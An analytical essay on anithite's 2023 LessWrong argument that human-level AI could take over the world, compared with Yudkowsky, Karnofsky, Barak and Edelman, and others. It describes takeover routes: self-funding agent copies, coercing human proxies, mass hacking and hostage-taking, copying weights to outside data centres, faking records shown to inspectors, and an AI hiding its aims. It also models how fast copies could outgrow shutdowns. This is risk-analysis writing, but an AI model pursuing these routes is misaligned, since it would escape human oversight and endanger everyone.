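# "Human level AI can plausibly take over the world": anithite's 2023 takeover sketch

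## The superintelligence stories the post argued against

"Human level AI can plausibly take over the world" is a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of arguments about dangerous AI. Its author, who writes as anithite, reports having a degree in mechatronics engineering. The post is about AI takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain control of the world against humans' will. Most well-known accounts of takeover center on a machine far smarter than any person. anithite thought the danger did not require such a machine, and complained that the usual story amounts to "technological magic".

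If the AI systems running the banks, power grids and armies of every large country stopped obeying their owners, and nobody could switch them off, that would be a takeover. An AI emptying a bank's accounts would be only a crime or an accident, because police, courts and engineers would still be there to respond.

Human-level AI plans and works about as well as a capable person. It could write a company's software, keep its books and negotiate with its suppliers by email, though unlike an employee it may run fast and in many copies. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, uses a more practical test in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, which is whether the AI can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically important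 activity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Today's Go programs are roughly that far ahead of human players, but only at Go.

Recursive self-improvement is one proposed way to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. An AI improves its own design, and each improved version is better at making the next improvement. For instance, an AI that writes software might rewrite the code used to train such AIs, and its successor would then do the same job better. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no opponent can stop its holder from taking control, such as a modern army would have over an eleventh-century one.

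### How the story runs

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) listed 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad reasoning ability that lets humans do science, will be lethal. MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, restated the case for newcomers in *The Problem* (2025). The story is much the same in both texts, but with different emphasis.

These stories start from the claim that AI progress will not stop at human ability. Yudkowsky's evidence is AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can also sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Software is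 also easy to alter, so an AI that helps improve AI could set off the feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

The next step is the AI's motive. An AI that reliably reaches difficult goals must work around obstacles, including people who might switch it off or change its goal. Money, computing power and control help with almost any goal, a point Yudkowsky calls instrumental convergence. Neither text assumes malice. MIRI compares the AI to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win and has no feelings about them. Combined with the claim that developers do not yet know how to put the goals they want into a system, this implies an AI that gains by removing humans from power. A clever AI would give no sign of this until it was nearly certain of winning.

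The AI then builds a weapon, and Yudkowsky's example is molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines molecule by molecule. In *AGI Ruin* the AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds better machinery, which then builds what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These feed on sunlight and air, multiply, spread around the planet on the wind, hide in human bloodstreams and attack everyone at once.

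Yudkowsky uses the beaker and the bacteria as an illustration, a "lower-bound model" of what a much greater intelligence could do. His general claim is that a sufficiently powerful mind with even a moderate connection to the world would easily build up overwhelming capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. The essay lists other abilities that would also be enough, including breaking out onto the internet and building something smarter on hacked computers, or understanding people well enough to manipulate them like machinery. Self-improvement is only one of several routes, so the argument does not depend on it. Yudkowsky does keep two premises. The AI's mental power is well above the human range, and humans must succeed on the "first critical try", because if they misjudge a system that powerful, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

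*The Problem* relies less on any particular weapon. It says that predicting in detail what a superintelligence would do seems impossible, and expects only generally that it would favour small machinery or engineered microbes, because small things can experiment, build and attack quickly. The argument rests mainly on speed of invention. *The Problem* compares a superintelligence, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. From this MIRI infers that a superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage soon after it arrives. The AI could also prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to work.

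Neither text spends long on human-level AI. MIRI thinks the category is misleading, since it expects weak systems to mix subhuman and superhuman skills and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an April 2023 restatement of Yudkowsky's case, gives the underlying reason, which is that speed, mathematical ability or the capacity to use more hardware could each carry an AI past human scientists. AI would stay at human level for long only if none of these advantages appeared. Someone who accepts this has little reason to ask what human-level AI could do on its own, because the stage would be brief.

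### Whether thinking can replace experiment

Sceptics object that proponents assume a cleverer AI would win without showing how. They consider AlphaZero a poor guide to science because Go has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner, and the program could produce its own evidence by playing itself, which a scientist cannot do. They also argue that adding minds does not reliably speed discovery. The world publishes more than a hundred times as many academic articles a year as it did seventy years ago, with no obvious matching acceleration in scientific or economic progress. Research is also limited by instruments, data and institutions, which more thinking does not supply.

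Manufacturing is even slower. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to production at scale. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to get running. An engineered microbe meant to kill nearly everyone on first use would need long trials on living organisms, because nobody can simulate a body well enough to skip them. The human helpers in the story would also be hard to recruit. History's great manipulators relied on personal presence and a record of success as well as on arguments, and if an AI had only money to offer, governments could freeze its bank accounts.

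MIRI concedes that a civilisation that thinks ten thousand times faster will not necessarily invent ten thousand times faster, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't let its owner shop a hundred times faster. But it argues that good thinkers can get by with fewer tests. Programmers at Google try several designs a day because testing is cheap, whereas the designers of a space probe plan carefully and simulate what they can because each real test is so expensive. To a very fast mind, every test would seem slow, so it would plan every project as carefully as a space probe. Other defenders add that an AI needs only one powerful technology, out of many candidates, for which intelligence can replace most of the experiments.

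This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks development times are fixed, but it doesn't estimate how much they would shrink, which is the point in dispute. MIRI says its imaginary nation makes two hundred years of scientific progress a week, then concedes a paragraph later that testing would slow the development of technology. Given that concession, the two hundred years figure describes the amount of thinking done, and it is unclear how much technology that thinking would produce.

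The nanotechnology example is specific enough to check, and *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, written by a computational physicist, examines it in detail. The nearest real research programme, the Nanofactory Collaboration, began in the early 2000s and aimed to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms with a mechanical tip. Its members hoped to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In one of their early simulations, a germanium-based tip failed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface in four attempts out of five, because the atoms came away again with the tip. In a later simulation by the programme, the same tool succeeded every time. Only one experimental team joined, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is so hard to image that the team could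 not have told whether a placement had worked. It then switched to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The physicist guesses that nanofactories are at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

That estimate assumes no intelligence explosion and looks mainly at the coming decade, so it cannot refute a story about a mind far beyond ours. It was not meant as a refutation of AI risk in general. Readers disagreed about how much it should change their views. Some thought very little, since nanotechnology was only an example and specially engineered bacteria might serve as well. Another commenter answered that anybody would become less confident in the conclusion if ten examples, each chosen as the clearest way to win, all failed, so the failure of one should lower their confidence somewhat. The second position seems right. Yudkowsky picked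 nanotechnology because its physics looked well studied, and the experimental record is weaker than that choice suggested.

### Three-dimensional chess

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, grant the proponents much more. They accept that AI will eventually far outperform all humans in many fields and, for argument's sake, that some AI will be able to carry out plans lasting years. They doubt that this would be enough to win, because humans would have powerful AI of their own. That AI would be restricted to short-term work, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, where people can judge each product on its merits. So a takeover requires both a powerful AI with long-term goals and several key fields in which only AIs with long-term goals are powerful, because otherwise the defenders keep up.

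Their main argument against that second condition is that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a crude one over a few days, but over a long enough period both do little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to behave similarly, which would make an AI engineer far more valuable than an AI chief executive. They cite Swedish army entrance examinations, in which the heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and medical doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

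Another argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding good results. If the reward arrives only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading into a dead end, only a fraction (1 − p)^H of attempts reach the reward. When p is 1 per cent, about 37 per cent of hundred-step attempts succeed, but only about one in 23,000 attempts of a thousand steps does. The learning signal would therefore shrink exponentially as plans get longer. This is a real difficulty when the only reward comes at the end, but developers who can score intermediate steps avoid much of it. The calculation applies to one way of training and does not set a limit on what AI can learn.

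They also doubt that runaway self-improvement is possible. If performance depends mostly on computing power and data, an AI that rewrites its own software will soon see diminishing returns and need more hardware to keep improving.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* drew many replies. One commenter under the forum copy said that a superintelligence with no edge in long-range planning would avoid long-range plans. It would do something short and direct where it did have an edge, such as hacking large numbers of computers and then designing nanotechnology. This answers the point about strategy, but it relies again on the inventions that the other sceptics doubt. A second commenter said that long-term AI could spread without dominating. Competition might push nearly everyone to use it even if its advantage were only as large as the gain from 50 per cent more computing power.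 Critics also rejected the comparison with the weather, because weather settles back to an average while wealth and technology accumulate. Humans who depend on AI for their defence also have to be sure that the AI is on their side.

Edelman, writing as benedelman, conceded that the evidence about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay, and that extracting safe short-term tools from a long-term system would more likely than not be extremely hard. These concessions don't undermine the essay's central comparison, in which an AI attempting a takeover has to beat people equipped with AI, not the unaided humans of the chess analogy.

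The essay unexpectedly implies that if superhuman strategy adds little, a human-level AI loses little by lacking it. The outcome would then depend on who has more computing power, money and willing helpers, and on whether the defenders' own AI stays loyal.

### Whether the danger depends on the disputed steps

Proponents generally answer that the danger does not depend on the details of these stories. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who holds that a person can reject most of the detailed assumptions, including nanotechnology and a sudden intelligence explosion, and still see that the outcome is bad once human intelligence is no longer the kind that matters. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The objections it addresses include impossible science-fiction technology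 and the time needed to develop a decisive advantage, according to its online *Resources for Chapter 6*. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, still thought the book left three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

All these versions rely on a disputed element, a mind that out-invents the human race. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* had already made a separate case in which "merely human-level" AI wins through numbers and resources. anithite also proposed to drop the superhuman mind, along with self-improvement and any unexplained turn to evil. If the argument still holds without them, the sceptics' best objections don't apply to it. But it then has to explain how an AI with no better ideas than ours could gather enough power to defeat us.

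## The trajectory anithite described, and how readers replied

anithite thought an AI with ordinary ideas could gain power by running many copies of itself. A copy is one running instance of a model, and many can run at once if there is computing power for them. In the comments that explain the post, on which this account of it rests, anithite argues that such an AI would not even need to outdo human experts at something like hacking or persuasion. The danger comes from the ability to "scale evil by applying more compute", meaning computing power.

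An AI that can copy itself only has to pay for a hundred more instances, each with the same skills and instructions as the first, while a human criminal who wants a hundred accomplices has to find, persuade and trust them. The author has suggested elsewhere that a human-level AI could run perhaps a million or more copies if it spread across all the large computer systems that serve AI models to users. anithite's comments on the post deal mainly with numbers and money, and barely address how quickly each copy would think or how the copies would coordinate. Coordination could be very difficult, since a million copies would have to divide up work and money and keep to one plan without anyone noticing their messages.

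### From a chatbot to real-world power

The story begins with one lonely person talking to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent can code, so it writes a simple program that sends requests to the model directly, which lets it keep thinking outside the conversation. API credits, which are prepaid use of a model that runs on its developer's computers, pay for this. The agent then bootstraps, using small initial resources to gain larger and larger ones. According to anithite, someone only has to buy enough credits for the agent to acquire its first real-world capabilities, and then it can get further resources for itself.

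The agent has no body, so it needs human proxies, people who act in the physical world for an AI because it has paid, deceived or coerced them. anithite emphasizes coercion. This account is meant to answer the common question of how an AI would act outside the computer.

The other common question is why the AI would be evil. anithite answers that giving a base model the right prompt would be enough. A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, and not yet to behave as an assistant. If the text so far reads like the plans of someone who wants to seize power, a good continuation is more of those plans. This is dangerous even if the model has no lasting goal of its own, as long as a program keeps prompting it for the next step and carries out the answer.

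The two halves of this account fit together loosely, because a lonely person with a chatbot would normally be using a model that its developer had already trained to refuse such requests, not a base model. For the story to work, either someone has to offer a very capable base model to the public or a user has to get around the assistant's training. anithite expected the second, writing in another discussion that people would do their best to break the safety training of even a well-behaved AI and would succeed.

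anithite also proposed a test that anybody could run. The user tells a current language model that they are writing a book about an evil AI taking over the world, and asks what its strategy might be if it isn't good enough at hacking to seize large numbers of AI chips. Coercion through human proxies should eventually come up. This is a weak test of the overall argument. The question rules out the most obvious alternative in advance, and a model that has read a lot of thrillers can suggest blackmail without being able to carry it out. It does support the narrower point that the AI wouldn't need to invent its strategy, because the strategy is already in books.

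### How quickly copies could multiply

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not anithite's. Suppose each copy costs $100 a week to run and earns $120, and the AI spends all its income on running more copies. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.2 each week, so one copy becomes 1.2^t copies after t weeks. There are a thousand copies after about 38 weeks and a million after about 76.

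If companies and police together find and shut down a fraction s of the copies each week, after those copies have spent a week earning, the weekly growth factor falls to 1.2 × (1 − s). Thousandfold growth then takes about 53 weeks if s is 5%, and about 90 weeks if s is 10%. Growth stops when s reaches one sixth, or about 17%, and above that the number of copies falls.

The result depends mostly on the profit margin, which self-improvement could raise. anithite called recursive self-improvement an unpredictable "black swan", but guessed that it would make an early human-level AI only 1.5 to 5 times faster. The gains would come from using the chips more fully and simplifying the model's calculations, and the AI would have to do a lot of thinking to get them. If a copy's earnings rise in proportion to its speed while its costs stay the same, $120 becomes $180 at 1.5 times the speed and $600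 at 5 times.

| Weekly income from a copy that costs $100 | Time to grow a thousandfold | Weekly shutdowns that stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | 142 weeks | 5% |
| $120 | 38 weeks | 17% |
| $180 (1.5 times faster) | 12 weeks | 44% |
| $600 (5 times faster) | 4 weeks | 83% |

So even the modest self-improvement that anithite expected could make a large difference. The scenario doesn't strictly need self-improvement, but without it, an AI with a thin margin would be much easier to stop.

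Assuming a constant margin favors the AI. A million copies at these prices would have to bring in $120 million a week, or more than $6 billion a year. Long before that, competition among copies offering the same work would push down its price, and crime on that scale would attract attention. Shutdowns would also tend to come all at once. If every copy runs on one developer's computers, the developer can stop them all in an afternoon by closing the accounts. To avoid this, the AI would need either accounts with several developers or its own computers and a copy of the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model).

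Growth need not be smooth either. anithite objected that one reader's argument worked only if this kind of takeoff was gradual. It could instead be sudden if somebody worked out how to build a much better agent from an existing model, or if a large organisation put a lot of money into a single attempt. An AI could also spend heavily at the start on tools that made an unprofitable activity profitable. anithite accepted that law enforcement's response might leave little time for such experiments, in which case the AI would need more resources at the outset to run many in parallel. If this is right, a long period without self-funding AI agents would be only weak evidence of safety, since a small improvement could take an agent from just below break-even to just above it.

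### The route through software flaws

anithite later described a more technical route, and asked whether an AI could take over the world with three abilities. It could carry out software projects from beginning to end. It could find security flaws about as well as the researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. And it could make reasonable plans, about as good as those of a person one standard deviation above average intelligence, which is roughly the level of the brightest sixth of the population. anithite specified that these should not be the film-style plots that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, seemed fond of.

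With these abilities the AI would break into more than 95% of the world's devices and hold the data and equipment hostage. It would avoid looking like a film villain, so that people would grudgingly cooperate. It would then have robots built to run the economy, with the approval of some humans, and finally it would kill everyone. anithite considered this one of the easier routes, provided the AI could find flaws on a large scale. An AI with only the software skills and a little practical engineering, some of which it could outsource, might still succeed through violence or coercion, but with a higher risk of failure.

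"Human-level" here includes elite skill. Project Zero's researchers are among the best in their profession, and the route needs every copy assigned to the work to match them. That is close to the premise about expert-level hacking that the post set out to do without, though it isn't superhuman in the sense of inventing new physics. The robots are another large requirement, because breaking into a factory's computers does not produce a machine that can repair a power line, and anithite covers this stage in only a few words.

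anithite also explained how the software skills might arise. Programming could become a game that an AI learns much as AlphaZero learned Go. A company would take large amounts of working software and have an AI turn it into small tasks, such as making a piece of code faster, fixing a bug or finding an input for which two functions give different answers. A computer can grade most of these automatically by timing the code and checking its output. anithite gave an 80% chance that turning a field of engineering into a game of this kind would produce superhuman ability in it, 18% that it would match the best humans and 2% that it would change nothing.

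The same method works badly for judgement. Asking people whether an action is immoral is slow and expensive, so a developer can collect millions of grades for fast code but far fewer for decent behaviour. anithite noted that this is a problem for anyone who wants the AI to avoid actions humans would disapprove of, and labelled the whole proposal an example of what not to do. The shortage of moral grades also suggests a second answer to the question of motive, because training that rewards results might produce a capable AI with little restraint even if nobody gave it a villain's prompt.

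### Plausible technology and "technological magic"

The complaint about magic comes from a comment that anithite labelled a rant. According to the comment, when sceptics doubt nanotechnology or superhuman persuasion, proponents reply that the AI will simply improve itself until it can do these things. But self-improvement also looks like magic to a sceptic, and proponents usually leave that objection unanswered.

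The author turned the complaint into practical advice in a later post, *When discussing AI doom barriers propose specific plausible scenarios*. Taken literally, a question about how an AI "would" do something asks for a prediction, and "I can't predict something cleverer than me" is a correct answer. But people who ask this usually want to know how an AI *could* do it, and one method that humans already use is enough to answer them. If someone doubts that an AI could make ice cubes, the best reply is that it could order an ice maker online and hire someone to set it up.

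The main example in *When discussing AI doom barriers propose specific plausible scenarios* is a question from Chris Anderson, the head of TED, who asked Yudkowsky after a talk for one or two ways an AI might get control of real-world resources. Yudkowsky replied that people in the eleventh century, given a design for an air conditioner, would be surprised when cold air came out, because they wouldn't know the law of nature behind it. The author accepts this as a prediction but argues that it doesn't show Anderson that takeover is possible. The author would have answered that internet-connected devices are mostly enough. An AI that controlled them could shut off phones and payment terminals, cut power to buildings through smart electricity meters and disable cars until people complied. Killing everyone while keeping the power stations and chip factories running would be harder, though an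 AI could wait for humans to build the machines it needed.

The author objected to this advice because a listener who hears about a specific attack may conclude that blocking it solves the problem. The reply was that people would be just as open to blackmail and deception even if computer security were perfect, and that believing in a real but fixable threat is better than believing an AI cannot affect the physical world at all. This seems reasonable as advice about persuasion, but it is incomplete as an argument that an AI could take over. Human hackers have shown that they can disable many kinds of device separately, while the scenario needs an AI to control most of them at once and keep that control while engineers try to take it back.

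anithite also thought an AI could use exotic technology. *Green goo is plausible*, which anithite posted in April 2023, argues that an AI could replace the human economy with engineered organisms. It cites the speed at which ordinary life grows. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes when food is plentiful, and algae can double in a day and a half. Evolution changes organisms only in small steps, whereas a designer could combine parts that would be useless individually. After a disease had killed the human population, the organisms would spread across the land and supply power to data centres. The post nevertheless concludes that hacking and coercion would be easier.

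A reader objected that one man with a lighter could destroy weeks of such growth, and that aircraft with herbicides move much faster than plants. anithite agreed that people could do a lot to stop it, and might even find uses for it, but pointed out that in the plan the humans are already dead. The same reader thought the rate of spread assumed a perfectly smooth planet with evenly distributed resources. anithite answered that the organism's main strength would be moving water and nutrients over long distances, which plants do badly. anithite gave no details on how a disease could kill nearly everyone, to avoid helping anyone make one. This was responsible, but the plan depends on that step and readers could not assess it.

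In a later review of *Green goo is plausible*, anithite conceded that the AI would practically have to build a scientific discipline from scratch, which many people would find implausible, and recommended "digital tyranny" as a better minimum case. An AI can take over by ruling through computers and leaving people alive to run the power stations, so it needs neither new organisms nor a robot workforce.

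### Whether the world is easy to take over

In a discussion of why people disagree about AI risk, anithite suggested that the difficulty of world takeover was a separate point of disagreement. Dictatorships run by people with human-level intelligence already govern a significant part of the world, so a digital dictatorship would require no new technology. The level of intelligence an AI would need to start rapidly gaining resources and doing more things at once was therefore "likely quite low", although this depended on how stable the competition between agents turned out to be.

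Another participant replied that the difficulty of takeover mostly followed from points already on the list. anithite disagreed and gave examples of people who accept that an AI could be very capable but expect everyone to unite against it, or trust existing computer and physical security to stop it. For anithite, the underlying question is why serious attacks are not already widespread. Security measures may prevent them, or the measures may be weak and the world safe only because the police discourage attackers and most people are not evil. In the second case, the world is vulnerable to an attacker that has no conscience and does not fear prison.

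That is probably the best argument in these exchanges, but it applies less well to the human proxies, who do fear prison. anithite acknowledged that there was no very good existence proof for some necessary steps, including persuading people to commit crimes and writing software secure enough to prevent a counter-coup. The comparison with dictators has a similar gap. Dictators usually take over a state that already has an army, a police force and a population used to obeying. They show that human intelligence is enough to keep control of a country, which is much weaker evidence than an outsider with some API credits winning control of the world would be.

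anithite did not think disaster was the most likely outcome. When a commenter argued that a method of controlling AI would probably be fatal if it failed before AI had stopped growing more capable, anithite answered that developers could stop early, and that near-human AI need not become superintelligence until they had solved the safety problems. But anithite also worried about selection. An AI willing to scam, hack or use violence has options that a well-behaved AI lacks, so unless people restrain the early systems very strictly, the nasty ones may come out ahead.

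anithite put the probability of doom at 30%. Of the remaining 70%, 20 points were for the possibility that larger models would somehow turn out to have the right goals without further work. The other 50 were for a good AI using one of the immoral strategies first, to pre-empt a bad one. Most of the author's hope therefore rested on a friendly AI doing something close to what the post warned about.

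## Other takeover stories that need no superhuman invention

anithite's agent starts with some prepaid credits and has to earn or extort everything else. Holden Karnofsky had begun from the other end in 2022, with the computing power that a developer would already have on the day it finished the first human-level AI.

### Outnumbering humanity

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the model will have enough machines to run many copies. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky estimated how many. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing such an AI would need. The inputs assume that the AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.

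- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work by one copy
- 10^16 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year) ≈ 317 million years

The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population, and over a hundred times the number of active and reserve troops in the US armed forces. If the training run took a year, the same machines could run all these copies at once. A three-month run would need machines four times as powerful, which could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

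The computing power assumed for running each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using the central estimate gives about 32 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces, so the argument would not change much. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently, so Karnofsky thought their numbers might quickly reach billions.

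In this scenario each AI needs only the abilities of a skilled person working remotely. Karnofsky compares them to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as ours, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He deliberately doesn't explain the motive, and assumes that humans keep building AIs that want to overthrow them and work together to do it.

To keep people from switching them off, the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories safely. Humans recruited with threats or a promise of good treatment after the takeover could rent the buildings in their own names, so the authorities would see an ordinary business. Or the AIs could exploit flaws in their developer's security and fake the records, so that a server farm that seemed to be making money for the company was really working for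 them. If armies already used AI to operate drones, the AIs might defend some territory themselves. The headquarters wouldn't have to stay secret once it could do enough damage, because governments might then hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

The argument depends on this step, and Karnofsky supports it only with a list of possibilities. He gives even less evidence that the copies could coordinate. A footnote suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

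Karnofsky also considers what would happen if people restricted human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power. The rest would be available to any AI that escaped. Carl Shulman, who discussed the essay with Karnofsky, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit some people and expand while looking like a group of traders who rent computers. This version is the closest to anithite's, though anithite's begins with a purchase rather than a break-in.

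### Whether anyone could use so many copies

In *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, an engineer and artist who claimed no specialist knowledge doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A manager at a commodity trading firm who was suddenly given a million staff would first have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy. A million surveillance drones might be easier to manage than a thousand office workers, who must do things in the right order and avoid getting in each other's way. New medicines and machines also need prototypes, trials and approval, and the AI's first developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up. But research may be easy to divide into separate tasks, companies could practise on weaker AI beforehand, and more powerful AIs might act as managers.

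The author nevertheless found the takeover plausible, and didn't think it depended on such large numbers. The reply also suggests an easier way for the AIs to get a headquarters, without tricking anyone into giving them one. If the United States and China were racing to build human-level AI, each government might build fortified research sites with their own power supply and an isolated staff. Defenses against foreign spies and missiles would also make the AIs harder to inspect or shut down.

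The first version of the reply miscalculated the cost of 10^30 operations. At a 2021 price of $1 for 10^17 operations, it said they would cost much more than the world's net wealth, which it put at $100 trillion. A commenter calculated the cost as $10 trillion, a tenth of that figure. The author corrected the cost and raised the estimate of world wealth to $510 trillion. The training run would still be far too expensive for any company at that price, but the author notes that computing costs halve every 2.5 to 4 years. If that continued from 2021 to 2036, the run would cost between $160 billion and $740 billion. Cotra expected the most anyone would pay for a single run to reach about $100 billion by 2040, so the author expected governments to be heavily involved.

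A year of work by one copy takes about 3.15 × 10^21 operations, which on the same pricing would have cost roughly $32,000 in 2021 and would cost between $500 and $2,300 in 2036. A copy that cheap could pay for more hardware out of modest earnings. So the corrected figures support Karnofsky's claim about growth, even if the first year's copies were idle much of the time.

### A copy in someone else's data centre

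*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs*, a 2023 work of fiction, follows one model almost hour by hour. An American company called Magma trains a language model on text, human feedback and a lot of programming. It also trains the model to find its own weaknesses, which makes the model superhuman at hacking. Magma then rewards it for making money, first in a simulated economy and then by running a real company with very little supervision. The model finds that stealing from small banks pays better than honest business, partly because it doesn't have to wait for slow humans, and training reinforces the behaviour each time it succeeds. When limits on its network traffic get in the way, the model breaks into another firm's data centre and starts a second copy of itself there.

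Magma notices something odd about 20 hours after the hacking began and shuts down the original model a couple of hours later. Persuading the US government to switch off the other data centre takes eight more hours. Investigators need another ten, bringing the total to about 40, to discover that more copies are running in China, Iran and Europe. These copies offer to help their host governments weaken the United States in return for computing power, and the Americans struggle to get anyone to shut them down. Epidemics begin after a week. After two weeks the most advanced system can design robots to replace human workers, and it later kills everyone so that it can increase the company's bank balance without interference.

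Writing the story led the author to conclude that almost any takeover by a human-level AI would require it to copy its weights to data centres that its developer does not control. The AI in the story is caught within a day and survives only because it is already running elsewhere, whereas a far cleverer AI might avoid detection until it had won. The author therefore thought that protecting the weights from the model itself could be an extremely promising safety measure, if someone can find a way to do it. By contrast, anithite's agent at first has no weights to copy.

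The model is human-level in a rather loose sense. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a related LessWrong discussion, notes that advanced systems will probably be far better than people at some tasks even if they are worse at others. Superhuman hacking is enough for the first two days of the story. The robots require much more ability, so the author makes the system "substantially smarter" within a week, which brings the ending close to the superintelligence story.

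One reader found the detail refreshing but the training implausible. The reader argued that even a walking robot with six motors is hard to transfer from simulation to reality, that a realistic simulation of a company would have to include most of the world, and that nobody would release such a system onto the internet without watching it closely. The author answered that language models learn from such varied material that they should adapt to reality more easily than robots do, and that some machine learning engineers admit to leaving a training run unchecked for a day. That admission makes the lack of supervision more believable, but it doesn't show that an AI trained in hour-long episodes could learn to run a company.

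Another commenter was more worried that somebody would build a hacking agent on purpose and misuse it. People were already giving language models untested access to files and the web. This scenario needs neither Magma's simulation nor a training accident, and it resembles anithite's idea that a person could supply the motive.

### A superintelligence without new technology

In Zvi Mowshowitz's 2023 thought experiment, a superintelligent AI is loose on the internet and aims to kill everyone. It is much faster than people and can copy itself, but it cannot improve its own design, use nanotechnology or synthetic biology, design new chips or control minds. It also has to follow a simple plan that a human could understand.

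In the plan, the AI makes money and pays or persuades people to do things for it. It stops anyone from creating a rival superintelligence and keeps gathering power. People notice, but do not shut down the internet. The AI's human helpers take control, it automates the infrastructure it needs, and finally it kills everyone. Mowshowitz split this into ten steps and asked Twitter users to rate each one, assuming the earlier steps had worked.

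Most respondents agreed that the AI could make money and hire people. They were divided on whether it could stop rivals, with 43.7% expecting success and 48.6% expecting failure. At the end, 34.1% thought the AI was favoured to win overall and 49.1% thought it was not.

Mostly the same respondents doubted the plan throughout, and roughly the same 30% rejected each of the last five steps, so the steps do not look independent. If they were, the plan would look fragile, because ten steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). About a third of respondents still expected humans to survive after the AI had taken control of the world and automated everything it needed. They had probably rejected the premise instead of estimating the step. The respondents were also Mowshowitz's own readers, not a sample of the public.

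Mowshowitz agreed with them that the plan depended on stopping rivals. If other superintelligences exist, they can fight back, and the contest becomes "a fair fight". Barak and Edelman had made much the same point when they argued that humans would have powerful AI of their own. The poll therefore does not answer their objection, even for an AI much smarter than anithite's.

Mowshowitz also took up anithite's question of why attacks that humans could already carry out are so rare. Mowshowitz answered that people lack the skill, find it hard to cooperate, fear retaliation and usually gain little, but admitted that these reasons don't fully explain it. One commenter said that a theory which predicts many more attacks than we see must have a serious gap, and that this should lower our confidence in its other predictions. Another said that ambitious people fail partly because they have one body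 and 24 hours a day, they fall ill, their allies betray them and their rivals sabotage them. An AI that ran many copies of itself would avoid the limits of body, time and illness, and perhaps disloyal allies. It would still face rivals, who would respond to its success at least as strongly as to a person's.

Mowshowitz also came to doubt the value of the exercise, because taking abilities away from a superintelligence to make the story realistic can lead people to imagine a film in which the human underdogs win.

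### Ordinary weapons and an automated economy

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, posted in April 2023, argues that drones, cyberweapons, engineered diseases and robots only slightly better than today's would be enough to defeat humanity. The title contrasts the computer in the *Terminator* films with the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz while feeding its technicians false readings. As precedents, it cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and the decline of chimpanzees. The Spanish won with ordinary attacks and sieges, helped by better weapons and resistance to disease. Humans have killed about 80% of chimpanzees in roughly a century, mostly through hunting, disease and the loss of forests, even though killing them is illegal.

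The AI in this story is already superhuman and hostile, and works as an adviser inside an AI company. It keeps giving the company improvements, which the company keeps secret to stay ahead. It also secretly takes over the systems of rival companies, or makes a deal with them. It then encourages everyone to use its robots. Within a few years, competition has pushed the United States, China and Russia into relying on them for industry and defence. By then the AI also controls what human inspectors see on their screens.

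According to the author, killing people would be easy at that point, and the hard part would be automating the economy first, which anithite also recognised. One commenter thought the AI could skip food, medicine and films and automate only what it needs, such as mining, transport, computers and weapons. That would reduce the work, but these industries are also among the hardest to run without people.

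Another argued that the story undermines the case for restricting AI research. If the AI needs robot factories, drones and laboratories to win, governments could keep those under human control and leave intelligence unregulated. This is a good objection to the claim that a superhuman AI is dangerous merely by existing. In the story, though, every country hands over its factories and weapons because the ones that refuse fall behind. The proposal would therefore work only if rival states agreed to it and could trust the inspections.

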